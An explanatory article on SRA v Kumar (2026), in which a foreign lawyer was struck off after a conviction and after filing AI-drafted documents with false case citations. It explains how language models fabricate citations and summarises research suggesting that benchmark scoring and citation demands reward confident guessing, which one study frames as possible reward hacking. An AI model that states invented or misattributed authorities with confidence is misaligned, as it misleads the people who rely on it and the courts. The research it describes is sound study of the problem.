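# SRA v Kumar (2026): the lawyer struck off after using AI-generated false citations in his own disciplinary case

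## The case and the people and bodies in it

In *SRA v Kumar* (2026), the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck Abhishek Kumar, a lawyer qualified abroad, off the register of foreign lawyers for England and Wales. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had brought the case because Kumar had been convicted of knowingly employing a man who had no right to work in the United Kingdom. Kumar defended himself and drafted his written response with generative AI. The response gave wrong references for court decisions and cited them for points they do not contain. When the SRA asked about the errors, he replied with an email, also drafted with AI, that contained more of them. The SRA added both documents to its allegations. The Tribunal said that either the conviction or the AI misconduct would have been enough on its own for it to strike him off.

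The case drew notice because of the AI-generated citations. In its judgment, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (2026) recorded that this was the first litigated case before it about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. The courts had already met the problem. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court invited the legal regulators to consider urgently what they should do beyond issuing guidance. The Tribunal accepted the SRA's view that the issue was one of "profound public importance". The Law Gazette took the outcome as a sign that the Tribunal would probably be hard on solicitors who mislead a court through AI. Kumar's case is in some ways an odd one from which to draw that conclusion, since he had no client and half of the proceedings concerned an offence unrelated to software.

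### The regulator and the Tribunal

The SRA regulates solicitors and some other lawyers in England and Wales. It writes their rules of conduct, investigates suspected breaches and decides which cases to prosecute. The rules relevant to this case are the SRA Principles 2019 (the Principles), a short list of ethical duties, and the SRA's code of conduct for individual lawyers (the Code). To have someone struck off, the SRA must apply to the Tribunal, where it is one of two parties and has to prove its allegations. A barrister, Joshua Hitchens, presented its case against Kumar.

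The Tribunal is a separate statutory body under the Solicitors Act 1974. The Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, appoints its members for five years, according to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The profession funds it through a levy on practising fees, which was £16.91 a head in 2025. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, scrutinises the budget. Two solicitors and one lay member hear each case. For Kumar, they were Paul Lewis, who chaired the panel, Heidi Hasan and the lay member, Damian Kearney.

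In 2025 the Tribunal received 164 cases, 102 of them from the SRA, and struck off 41 people. That year it also ordered the SRA to pay £209,242 in costs in matters where the SRA had failed to prove allegations.

### What a registered foreign lawyer may do

Kumar, who was 41 at the time of the judgment, joined the register of foreign lawyers on 6 December 2018. He was never a solicitor, though he told the Tribunal that he had enrolled on a course to become one. A registered foreign lawyer belongs to a regulated legal profession outside England and Wales and has the right to practise in it. Foreign lawyers register mainly so that they can own or manage law firms. The SRA explains in its guidance, *Registered Foreign lawyers*, that a foreign lawyer must register before becoming a manager or part-owner of most of the law firms it authorises.

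Registration also widens the work a foreign lawyer may do. English law reserves certain activities, such as the formal conduct of litigation, for people with specific authorisation. Most legal advice is not reserved. A registered foreign lawyer may advise on both English law and the law of their home country, and may help with litigation under supervision. If the firm has the necessary authorisation, the lawyer may also argue cases before a first-tier immigration tribunal. The lawyer may not work as a sole practitioner or freelancer. Registered foreign lawyers must follow the same Principles and Code as solicitors, and the SRA applies the Principles "at all times".

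### The immigration offence

From July 2016 Kumar represented a man, whom the Tribunal calls only "the Client", in immigration matters through a firm called Kim's Law. The client had entered the UK in April 2013 and overstayed. His asylum claim was withdrawn in September 2019, and a further application for leave to remain failed that November. Kumar had dealt with the Home Office about the case, so he knew that the client could not lawfully live or work in the UK. On 19 August 2020 Home Office investigators found the client at a law firm, where he told them that he did administrative work and was paid in cash.

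It is unclear exactly where this happened. The Tribunal placed the visit at "the Firm", its label for Rivington Solicitors, a south-east London practice that then employed Kumar and has since closed. Kumar maintained that the conduct was part of his work for Kim's Law, in Hounslow, and that his record at Rivington was clean. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (2026) lists both firms in its published notice of the prosecution. The Tribunal elsewhere described the client as having more than minimal responsibilities in "the Respondent's business", which fits Kumar's account better, but its decision did not depend on the location.

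Section 21 of the Immigration, Asylum and Nationality Act 2006 makes it a crime to employ an adult knowing that their immigration status bars them from the job. Kumar pleaded not guilty in August 2022. As the trial approached, he asked to enter his plea again and pleaded guilty. He was convicted on 29 January 2024. On 26 April 2024, Judge Edmunds KC sentenced him to a 12-month community order with 150 hours of unpaid work.

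The judge's remarks were severe for a sentence of that size. Kumar had "intimate knowledge" of the restrictions and had helped the client with his applications. He still employed the client for months and relied on him to open the business and handle money, as mobile phone records showed. The judge assessed Kumar's culpability as high. On harm, the judge said that Kumar had deliberately breached provisions meant to combat overstaying, and that cash-in-hand work of this kind exploited the worker and damaged the job prospects of people entitled to work. Kumar had lied when questioned at the start of the investigation, and he was still playing down what he had done.

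Kumar was almost certainly convicted at Isleworth Crown Court, but the Tribunal's judgment is inconsistent on this point. The allegation names the Central Criminal Court (the Old Bailey), and City AM repeated this in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI evidence*. Elsewhere the Tribunal referred to the "Central Crown Court at Isleworth", but no court has that name. Kumar referred to Isleworth Crown Court in his written response, as did the Solicitors Regulation Authority (2026) in an earlier version of its notice.

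Before the Tribunal, Kumar accepted the conviction but disputed its basis. He said that he had changed his plea because he was too ill, physically and mentally, to endure a trial, and that the plea was not an admission of dishonest intent. He also said that he had told Rivington about the investigation and had believed the firm would notify the SRA. He thought a further sanction would be an "unfair double punishment" because he had already completed his sentence.

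None of this helped him much. The SRA had not alleged dishonesty, and the offence required only that he knowingly employed the man. Under the Tribunal's procedural rules, a certified copy of the certificate of conviction proves the conviction, and the facts on which the court based it are conclusive except in exceptional circumstances. The Tribunal found the allegation proved in full. It found that Kumar had failed to uphold the rule of law and the administration of justice (Principle 1), had put public trust in the profession at risk (Principle 2) and had acted without integrity (Principle 5). Integrity here means keeping to the ethical standards of one's profession, which is a wider duty than honesty.

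### Statements, answers and authorities

If Kumar had left his defence there, this would have been a routine case about a conviction. The second allegation arose from the paperwork, which follows a set order under the Tribunal's *Solicitors (Disciplinary Proceedings) Rules 2019*.

The SRA opens a case with a Rule 12 statement, which sets out its allegations and the facts and documents supporting them. A solicitor member of the Tribunal then reads the statement and, if there is an arguable case, certifies that there is a "case to answer". The respondent then files an answer, which must state which allegations he admits and which he denies, with reasons for the denials. The rules do not require case law in this document, but Kumar included some in the answer he filed on 12 March 2026 (the Answer).

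If the SRA learns of something new, it can add allegations in a Rule 14 statement, which must be certified in the same way. The SRA needs the Tribunal's permission only if more than 12 months have passed since the original application or fewer than 30 days remain before the hearing. Its Rule 14 statement against Kumar, dated 4 June 2026, came within five months of the first statement and 55 days before the hearing. It covered the Answer and the email of 9 April 2026 in which Kumar tried to explain and correct the Answer (the April email).

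The SRA complained about the authorities cited in both of Kumar's documents. An authority is a decided case or other legal source that a lawyer cites to support a legal argument. Evidence is used to establish what happened, so City AM's phrase "fake AI evidence" confuses the two. The SRA alleged errors about what earlier courts had decided, which Kumar's opponent and the Tribunal could look up.

People usually look up a judgment by its neutral citation, which gives the year, court and number. *Ayinde* is [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin), which means judgment number 1383 of 2025 from the Administrative Court, part of the High Court of England and Wales. The High Court prints the citation at the top of the judgment, as in *Mr Ashley Hurst -v- Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026), where it appears above the court's own case number. The citation is "neutral" because it belongs to no publisher. Law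 reports, which are edited collections of important judgments, have their own references, so one decision can have several. For *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025), the law-reporting body ICLR lists both the neutral citation [2025] EWHC 1167 (Admin) and [2025] 4 WLR 63, which refers to a volume of the Weekly Law Reports.

One wrong digit in a neutral citation leads to a different case or to none, and one of Kumar's references led to an intellectual property dispute. False citations include cases that do not exist, misquoted cases and cases that do not support the point made. The mildest kind is a citation error, which gives a real case the wrong year or number.

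### The timeline and the order

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2018 | Kumar joins the register of foreign lawyers |
| 19 August 2020 | Home Office investigators find the client at work |
| 29 January 2024 | Kumar's conviction, on a guilty plea |
| 26 April 2024 | Sentence: 12-month community order, 150 hours of unpaid work |
| 7 November 2025 | The SRA decides to refer Kumar to the Tribunal |
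| 8 January 2026 | Rule 12 statement |
| 12 March 2026 | Kumar files the Answer |
| 8 April 2026 | The SRA's barrister finds false citations in the Answer, and the SRA writes to Kumar |
| 9 April 2026 | Kumar sends the April email |
| 13 April 2026 | The SRA queries the April email; Kumar admits that he drafted it with AI too |
| 16 April 2026 | Case management hearing, at which Kumar confirms that he does not contest the conviction |
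| 4 June 2026 | Rule 14 statement |
| 25 June 2026 | Kumar's answer to the Rule 14 statement |
| 29 July 2026 | Hearing |
| 25 August 2026 | Date of the written judgment |
| Early September 2026 | The Tribunal publishes the judgment |

The press reported the striking-off in September, but Kumar had almost certainly lost his registration by then. The Tribunal panel normally announces the sanction at the end of the hearing and sends the parties an order confirming it. The full written reasons follow, in this case 27 days later. The SRA's notice fits that sequence, since it reports the 29 July hearing and the striking-off together and refers to the judgment as still to come. It gives no separate date for the order taking effect, so dating the order to the end of July is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

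The SRA's guidance lists jobs that a foreign lawyer can do without registration, so City AM's report that Kumar "can no longer practise law" goes too far. Such a lawyer may be an employee of an authorised firm, an in-house adviser to a business or a member of a foreign law firm, as long as the job involves no immigration work and no reserved activities beyond the statutory exemptions. But without registration Kumar cannot manage or part-own most SRA-authorised firms, and he loses the extra rights that came with his status. The heaviest loss is probably immigration work, his specialism, for which an unregistered foreign lawyer needs authorisation from a different regulator, the Immigration Advice Authority.

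The guidance describes foreign lawyers in general and does not deal with one whom the Tribunal has removed, so it does not establish that a regulated firm could simply hire Kumar. The Tribunal can make a separate order under section 43 of the Solicitors Act that stops a person from working in a legal practice without the regulator's consent, but its order against Kumar contains no such term. Removal from an English register does not cancel a qualification he holds elsewhere, which is a matter for the profession that admitted him. He may later apply to rejoin the register.

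Kumar has appealed to the High Court, and the order remains in force until that court decides, according to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's web page for the case (2026). The page gives no grounds or hearing date. City AM, the Law Gazette and Legal Futures, in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, do not mention an appeal, perhaps because of the timing. According to the Tribunal's *Appeals* page, parties have 21 days to appeal from the day they receive the written judgment. The High Court described the same rule in *Venkateshwarlu Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, saying that when the reasons come after the decision, time runs from when the reasons are sent. If Kumar received the written judgment on 25 August, he had until 15 September to appeal.

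## How generative AI produces false citations

Kumar's false citations came from generative AI, software that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next. The Tribunal's judgment does not name the product he used, but most such products run on a large language model, and researchers understand fairly well how these models get citations wrong.

### How a model writes a citation

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or a few digits. The model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given all the text so far. The software then picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. This process doesn't involve looking anything up unless the product also has a search function.

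English legal writing contains many thousands of references in the form [2025] EWHC 1383 (Admin), which is the reference for *Ayinde*. A model learns this pattern easily, so it will almost certainly produce a number after "EWHC". Producing the right number is much harder, because judgments are numbered roughly in the order they come out, and 1383 can't be worked out from the dispute between Ayinde and Haringey. The model can produce it reliably only if the training text had that number next to that name, preferably many times.

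Suppose, for illustration, that a model has an 80% chance of getting each of the four digits right, independently of the others. It will then get the whole number right only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and a reader cannot tell from the number's appearance whether it is correct. This calculation is simplified, because real models may produce several digits as one token and each token depends on the ones before it.

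The model generates its description of what a case decided in the same way. After a case name and the words "in which the court held that", the most likely continuation is the kind of sentence lawyers write at that point, on the subject under discussion. If the user has asked for an argument for a lighter penalty, the sentence will tend to support one, whatever the court decided.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical proof of the intuition about arbitrary numbers. ("Hallucination" is the researchers' usual word for a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.) The proof starts from an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid when half are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can be used for this sorting by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. The paper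 proves that a model's rate of false statements is at least twice its rate of sorting mistakes, minus two terms that are usually small. The first is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, which is tiny when there are thousands of possible wrong numbers and only one right one. The second measures how far the model's probabilities differ from real frequencies.

Models recognise and produce correct spelling well because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. This applies to a "base" model, which has learned only to predict text and has not yet been trained further to act as an assistant. Case numbers are much like birthdays. The reference for a famous appeal appears in thousands of documents,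 while the reference for an ordinary disciplinary appeal appears in perhaps a handful.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) is consistent with this account. A law graduate checked the legal sources that three older models (o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus) had cited in exam answers. 66.9% of the precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the statutory provisions. This is likely because the articles of a civil code recur throughout a country's legal writing, while most individual decisions do not.

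### Why a guess is likelier than a gap

A careful trainee who could not remember a case number would leave a blank and look it up later. Published judgments and articles, the sort of text a model learns from, seldom contain such blanks, so a model is unlikely to produce one. Later training could correct this by rewarding the model for admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual tests instead discourage such admissions because they work like school exams.

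Suppose again that a model has a 41% chance of getting a case number right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess earns 0.41 points on average. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, a guess would average 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18 points, and leaving a blank would be better. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers use scores like these to choose between versions of a model, which tends to favour versions that guess.

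In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. They then had each model answer twice, compare its two answers and decline to answer if they disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. With OpenAI's GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% and right ones from 49% to 42%. A lawyer would gladly accept fewer right answers in return for far fewer wrong ones, but a developer who looked only at the share of right answers would have rejected the method for all four models.

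Training on human ratings also encourages false citations. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). A rater who does not check a false citation will find it as convincing as a true one.

One study has tested this explanation fairly directly on citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some base models and others with further training. When the prompt asked for at least two supporting citations, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 34% to 74% among the models with further training. It fell from 9% to under 1% among the base models, though these rarely cited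 anything. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources produced much less fabrication than asking for citations, so length alone does not explain the rise.

Naboulsi had also predicted that further training would increase fabrication most on questions about obscure but real works, where the incentive to bluff is strongest, but this did not happen. The models may have been following the instruction to supply citations, and Naboulsi concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Under either explanation, a lawyer who asks such a model for authorities will usually get some, whether or not they have a sound basis.

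Others doubt that better tests would solve the problem. Tangermann, in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, quotes Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, as arguing that AI companies have no economic incentive to fix hallucinations. That may be true of a general chatbot whose users dislike hearing "I don't know", but it is less convincing for legal products, whose customers can lose their careers over a wrong answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a more theoretical objection, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program would never hallucinate if it replied only from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know". Their answer seems more useful for case references, because the number of decided cases is finite and a tool can always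 decline to answer.

Instructions from the user help only a little. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested the effect of telling three open models not to guess if they were uncertain of a citation. Among the answers that scored poorly, the share that still gave a specific citation or case fell from 100% to 63% for one model and from 90% to 70% for another, but barely changed for the third. The number of correct citations stayed near zero throughout, because the instruction could not supply references that the models had never learned.

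### Why a request for corrections can add new errors

A user who suspects a mistake may ask the same tool to correct it. The model then predicts its next words from text that includes its first answer and the user's complaint. The likely continuation is an apology and a replacement citation, but the complaint contains no information about which number is correct. If each replacement had a 41% chance of being right, about six in ten would be wrong. The true odds may be worse, because the training text probably covered the references that were wrong the first time least. An explanation of legal errors also tends to cite further authorities, each of which may be false. Kumar's April email, which was drafted with AI to correct his AI-drafted Answer, contained new false citations.

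Models are better at judging a citation in front of them than at recalling one. Chen and colleagues planted errors such as wrong volume and page numbers in passages of legal analysis and asked 21 models to find and correct them. The models scored between 41 and 76 out of 100, but none reached 7 when they had to supply the citations themselves. The correction scores may overstate the models' ability. A very small model that could recall almost no citations scored 58 on corrections, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 45, so models may earn marks just for being ready to call citations wrong. The test also used planted errors rather than the models' own. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of training methods, cites earlier findings that general models, especially smaller ones, struggle to identify and correct their own errors without outside feedback.

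Access to outside information makes AI much better at detecting false citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted false citations into extracts from US appeal briefs. GPT-5 caught 58% of them on its own and 84% when it could search the web and a case-law database. Even with search, only 41% of the passages it flagged were false.

Kalai and colleagues also reduced errors without any outside source by asking the model twice, but this worked only because the model withdrew its answer when the two attempts disagreed. A user who demands a corrected citation is asking the model to replace its first answer rather than withdraw it.

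### Tools that search a database first

Many legal research products search a collection of cases before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software retrieves passages that seem relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then predicts its answer from text that includes the real case names and references, so it can copy the number 1383 instead of reconstructing it from training. The user can usually click through to the judgment.

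Letting a model search for sources removes much of the guesswork about whether a case exists and what its number is. But if the search finds nothing useful, the model can still fill the gap from memory, and according to Kalai and colleagues, the usual scoring still rewards it for doing so. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) says that a model may also corrupt the details of a reference while processing the search results.

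Errors are harder to detect when a model cites a real case but summarises it wrongly. A judgment may set out the losing side's argument at length, quote an earlier decision only to depart from it, or lay down a rule with an exception two paragraphs later. A model that condenses the judgment into one sentence can pick the wrong part. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes errors of this kind, in which a model has the authoritative text in front of it and still misstates the holding or credits a legal standard to the wrong authority. Because the link works and the reference is correct, checking that the case exists will not reveal the error.

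Early legal products had this problem too, although LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its tool, Lexis+ AI. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested that tool and two from Thomson Reuters on a set of legal queries registered in advance. It counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. According to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34%. All three did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model. A link can be genuine even when the sentence next to it is inaccurate, so LexisNexis's promise about linked citations could be literally true even though some of its tool's answers were wrong.

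### Measured error rates

Models invent cases far less often than they used to. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, which found hallucination rates from 58% for ChatGPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2 on questions about US federal court cases. The questions covered various facts about a case, so these rates are not directly comparable with later counts of false citations.

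Liu and colleagues ran the most useful of the recent experiments, because they asked for the kind of document in which false citations get people into trouble. They gave the same 92 prompts for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers checked all of them against the legal databases CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, an increase too large to put down to chance.

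Even at a rate of 6.57%, the risk of a false citation is much higher across a whole document than for a single citation. The last column below shows the chance that a document with ten citations contains at least one false one, assuming for simplicity that errors occur independently.

| Model | False citations | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 94% |
| Best GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 12% |
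| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | 49% |

Errors probably cluster in documents on obscure subjects, which would make the true chances somewhat lower. On the other hand, newer models put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases. The percentages are also minimums, because Liu and colleagues did not count real cases cited for points they do not support.

Chen and colleagues report much worse results on a much harder task. They described the legal problem in each of 1,000 US judgments and asked models without search to list the authorities the court had cited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 6.8 out of 100. A model got no credit for naming a real and relevant case that the court had not cited, so the score does not measure how often models invented cases. But the models hardly ever declined to answer. For every model, at least 89% of low-scoring answers named a specific citation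 or case.

The evidence on tools that search is more encouraging but less complete. Vals AI (2025), a company that tests AI products, put 200 US legal research questions to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Accuracy made up half of the score, and valid, relevant sources another 40%. Both the specialist tools and ChatGPT were more accurate than the lawyers who answered for comparison, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). However, the lawyers outscored the tools on the more complex questions by an average of nine percentage points, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025). LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the results do not show how much their products have improved since 2024.

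All such rates depend on the database used for checking, because a real case that is missing from the database looks the same as an invented one. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same AI-written text against two copies of a national case registry, taken ten weeks apart. Against the earlier copy, 15–21% of the citations appeared false, compared with 0.1–1.1% against the later one, and the ranking of the four systems also changed. Liu and colleagues reduced the risk of counting real cases as false by using Westlaw as well as a free database, which is a reason to trust their figures more than most.

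Nearly all of this testing concerns US law. According to LLRX's overview of the field, *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), models do best on prominent courts and large jurisdictions, which dominate the training text, and worst on local law and lower courts. English law is not obscure, but appeals by disciplined solicitors are a small part of it, so a model without search would probably do worse on them than the US averages suggest.

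## What was wrong in Kumar's two documents and how it was found

The SRA's complaint about Kumar's documents concerned four cases, all of them court decisions about the discipline of solicitors. Paragraph 5 of the judgment, *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026), lists the faults that the SRA alleged in the authorities he cited. They:

- did not exist;
- had incorrect citations;
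- misquoted the principles set out in the judgments;
- did not contain the passages that Kumar quoted from them; or
- did not support the points for which he cited them.

The SRA joined these with "and/or", so it did not have to prove all five. The list does not link each fault to a particular case, but the SRA's detailed submissions make the links fairly easy to work out. *Chan* and *James* had incorrect citations. *James* and *Baxendale-Walker* did not contain words that Kumar had put in quotation marks. *Day*, *Baxendale-Walker* and *Chan* did not support what he said about them. Misquoting a principle overlaps with citing a case for the wrong point, but it fits *James* best, because the judges there did discuss the principle Kumar had in mind and he got it wrong. The description "did not exist", in its ordinary sense, does not fit any of the four cases.

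### The four cases

| Case and correct reference | Reference Kumar gave | What he said it held | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SRA v Chan*, [2015] EWHC 2659 (Admin) | Answer: [2020] EWHC 1502 (Admin). April email: correct | A practitioner's health must count when the Tribunal assesses his conduct (April email) | Fines of £15,000 were too light for two solicitors involved in tax avoidance schemes |
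| *SRA v James, MacGregor and Naylor*, [2018] EWHC 3058 (Admin) | Answer: [2018] EWCA Civ 1420. April email: [2018] EWCA Civ 2057 | "Significant mental health issues" can bring a lawyer within a "small category of cases" with a milder sanction (April email) | The Tribunal should have struck off three dishonest solicitors despite their stress and other difficulties |
| *SRA v Day*, [2018] EWHC 2726 (Admin) | Correct | The Tribunal must consider whether a sanction is proportionate, given the lawyer's circumstances and the risk to the public (Answer) | The Tribunal had been entitled to clear a law firm and three of its solicitors |
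| *Baxendale-Walker v Law Society*, [2007] EWCA Civ 233 | Correct | The SRA must act fairly (Answer). The SRA must act as a "prosecutor" in the public interest (April email) | A regulator should not ordinarily pay costs merely because it failed to prove a charge |

For *Chan* and *James*, the Tribunal recorded only that the references in the Answer were wrong, not what the Answer had used the cases to argue. The table's claims for these two cases therefore come from the April email.

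*Chan* concerned a Harrogate firm, Abode Solicitors, and schemes to avoid stamp duty land tax, which people pay when they buy property. The Tribunal fined Richard Chan and Rajob Ali £15,000 each. The SRA appealed and largely won. According to Legal Futures' *High Court demands stronger penalties for solicitors who ran SDLT avoidance schemes*, Lord Justice Davis said that the Tribunal had "seriously underestimated the gravity of its own findings" and sent the case back for a new decision on sanction. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Case update* (2015) also describes the ruling as one about a fine that did not match the misconduct. The SRA told the Tribunal that *Chan* was no authority for Kumar's point about health. It also asked Kumar which passages he meant, and the judgment does not record that he named any.

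Of the four cases, only *James* dealt with the subject for which Kumar cited it, as Hitchens, the SRA's barrister, accepted. In *Solicitors Regulation Authority v James* (2018), the Tribunal had found three solicitors dishonest but had not struck them off, partly because of their mental health. The High Court allowed the SRA's appeals and struck off all three. Lord Justice Flaux referred to a "small residual category of cases" in which a dishonest solicitor may receive a lesser sanction. Kumar's "small category of cases" omits only the word "residual", so it may be a misquotation rather than a pure invention. But Flaux held that stress and depression could not on their own put a case in that category, which is close to the opposite of Kumar's point. Kumar's other quoted phrase, "significant mental health issues", does not appear in the judgment, although "mental health issues" appears many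 times.

Kumar gave the correct reference for *Day*. The case arose from claims that the firm Leigh Day had brought for Iraqi civilians against the Ministry of Defence. After a six-week hearing in 2017, the Tribunal cleared the firm and three of its solicitors, and the SRA appealed. *Solicitors Regulation Authority v Day & Ors*, a summary on the legal website Crimeline, describes a dispute about whether the Tribunal's findings of fact and its view of the solicitors' conduct were reasonably open to it. The judges held that they were, and the SRA lost, as the Law Gazette also reported. The Tribunal had not sanctioned anyone, so the judges had no sanction to review. In paragraph 60, which the SRA quoted against Kumar, they noted that questions of sanction would arise only if the appeal succeeded.

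Paul Baxendale-Walker, a solicitor, gave a bank a reference vouching for the integrity of a man he had never met. The Tribunal suspended him for three years. The Law Society, which was then the regulator, failed to prove a second charge, so the Tribunal ordered it to pay 30% of his costs. A lower court reversed the costs order and told him to pay 60% of the Law Society's costs. In *Baxendale-Walker v The Law Society* (2007), the Court of Appeal upheld both the suspension and the new costs order.

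Kumar's Answer cited this decision as establishing that the SRA must act fairly. The SRA agreed that it must, but the judgment does not establish this and never mentions the SRA. The word "fairness" appears in it twice, both times in connection with costs. At paragraph 32 it is part of an argument by Baxendale-Walker's barrister, which the judges rejected, and at paragraph 42 it refers to the 60% order. The Tribunal's account of the SRA's case cites "paragraph 2" instead of 42, probably a typing error, since paragraph 2 mentions the 60% but not fairness.

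Kumar wanted a lenient outcome, and three of these decisions would have hurt his case. In *Chan* and *James*, the High Court held that the Tribunal had been too lenient. In *Baxendale-Walker*, the Court of Appeal upheld a long suspension for writing a careless and untrue letter, even though the Law Society had not alleged dishonesty over it. The solicitors in *Day* won, but the issue was whether they had done anything wrong, so the decision could not help Kumar, who did not contest his criminal conviction. A lawyer who had read all four decisions would probably not have chosen them.

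### The exchange of 8 to 13 April

Kumar filed the Answer on 12 March, as the Tribunal had directed. No one challenged it until 8 April, when the SRA's barrister reviewed it and noticed that some references were wrong and that some cases did not match the points made. The judgment does not mention any detection software, and he would not have needed any, because each error can be found by looking up the reference or reading the case.

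The SRA wrote to Kumar the same day. It referred him to *Ayinde*, the leading High Court judgment on false citations produced with AI, and asked him for:

- copies of the authorities in the Answer;
- confirmation of whether he had used AI to prepare it; and
- an explanation of how he had come to cite any authorities that did not exist.

The request for copies was probably the most useful to both sides. A lawyer who has read a judgment can send it quickly. If Kumar had not read *Chan* and *James*, he would have had to look for them using the references in the Answer, and would have discovered that the references were wrong.

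He replied the next day with the April email. He admitted he had used AI to draft the Answer and to find case law. He apologised, said he had not meant to mislead anyone, and referred to stress and his mental health. He then offered revised citations and explanations, which he had also drafted with AI.

The email corrected one reference, giving the right year and number for *Chan*. Kumar also appeared to withdraw *Day* rather than correct the error.

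The reference for *James* was still wrong. Kumar replaced [2018] EWCA Civ 1420, which belongs to an intellectual property case, with [2018] EWCA Civ 2057, and presented this as correct. "EWCA Civ" means the Court of Appeal's civil division, but *James* is a High Court decision, so both references named the wrong court as well as the wrong number. This is the kind of error to expect from a model told only that its first answer was wrong.

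Kumar also cited *Baxendale-Walker* again, this time for a different point that it does not establish, that the SRA had a duty to act as a "prosecutor" in the public interest. The SRA took the quotation marks to mean that the word came from the judgment, where it does not appear. Quotation marks around a single word can also show emphasis, but Kumar later accepted that the email relied on inaccurate quotations.

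The rest of that sentence was more accurate. At paragraph 40, the Court of Appeal did say that the Law Society was acting in the public interest when it brought disciplinary cases. But the judges said this to explain why it should be protected from costs orders, since a regulator that had to pay whenever it lost might become reluctant to prosecute. They did not set out a duty that a solicitor could use against the regulator.

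The claims about health in *Chan* and *James* may also have been new, but it is hard to be sure without a record of what the Answer said about those cases. Correcting the reference for *Chan* made the error harder to spot. A reader who looked up the old reference would not have found *Chan* and would have had reason to be suspicious. The new reference leads to a real judgment with the right name, so a reader would have to read the judgment to learn that it does not contain the point Kumar cited it for.

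The SRA checked the new claims too. The following Monday, 13 April, it told Kumar that it could not find his quotations in *James* or the word "prosecutor" in *Baxendale-Walker*, and asked which passages of *Chan* he relied on. It had concluded that AI had also drafted the email, and asked him to confirm this. It again asked for copies of the authorities.

Kumar answered that day. He admitted using AI for the email, accepted that it contained errors, apologised again and said that he lacked the expertise to verify the software's output. Lack of expertise is a weak explanation for some of the errors, because the *Baxendale-Walker* judgment is only 42 paragraphs long and anyone can search it for the word "prosecutor" in a few seconds.

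Kumar now relied on only two authorities, *James* on mental health and *Baxendale-Walker* on "procedural fairness". Procedural fairness means a fair process, such as the chance to know the case against you and respond to it. Hitchens pointed out that *Baxendale-Walker* dealt with the fairness of a costs order. Kumar had therefore repeated an error from the Answer, in slightly different words, in the same message in which he apologised for the errors in the email.

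Kumar also said that he could not supply "professional PDF copies" of the cases. The SRA had not asked for any particular format, and the full texts of *James* and *Baxendale-Walker* are free online. The SRA inferred that even by 13 April he might not have read the authorities he relied on. The Tribunal recorded this argument and made no specific finding about it, but the inference is strong. If Kumar had read the cases on a website, he could have sent links. Reading them would also have shown him that they did not contain his quotations and that most of them favoured the SRA.

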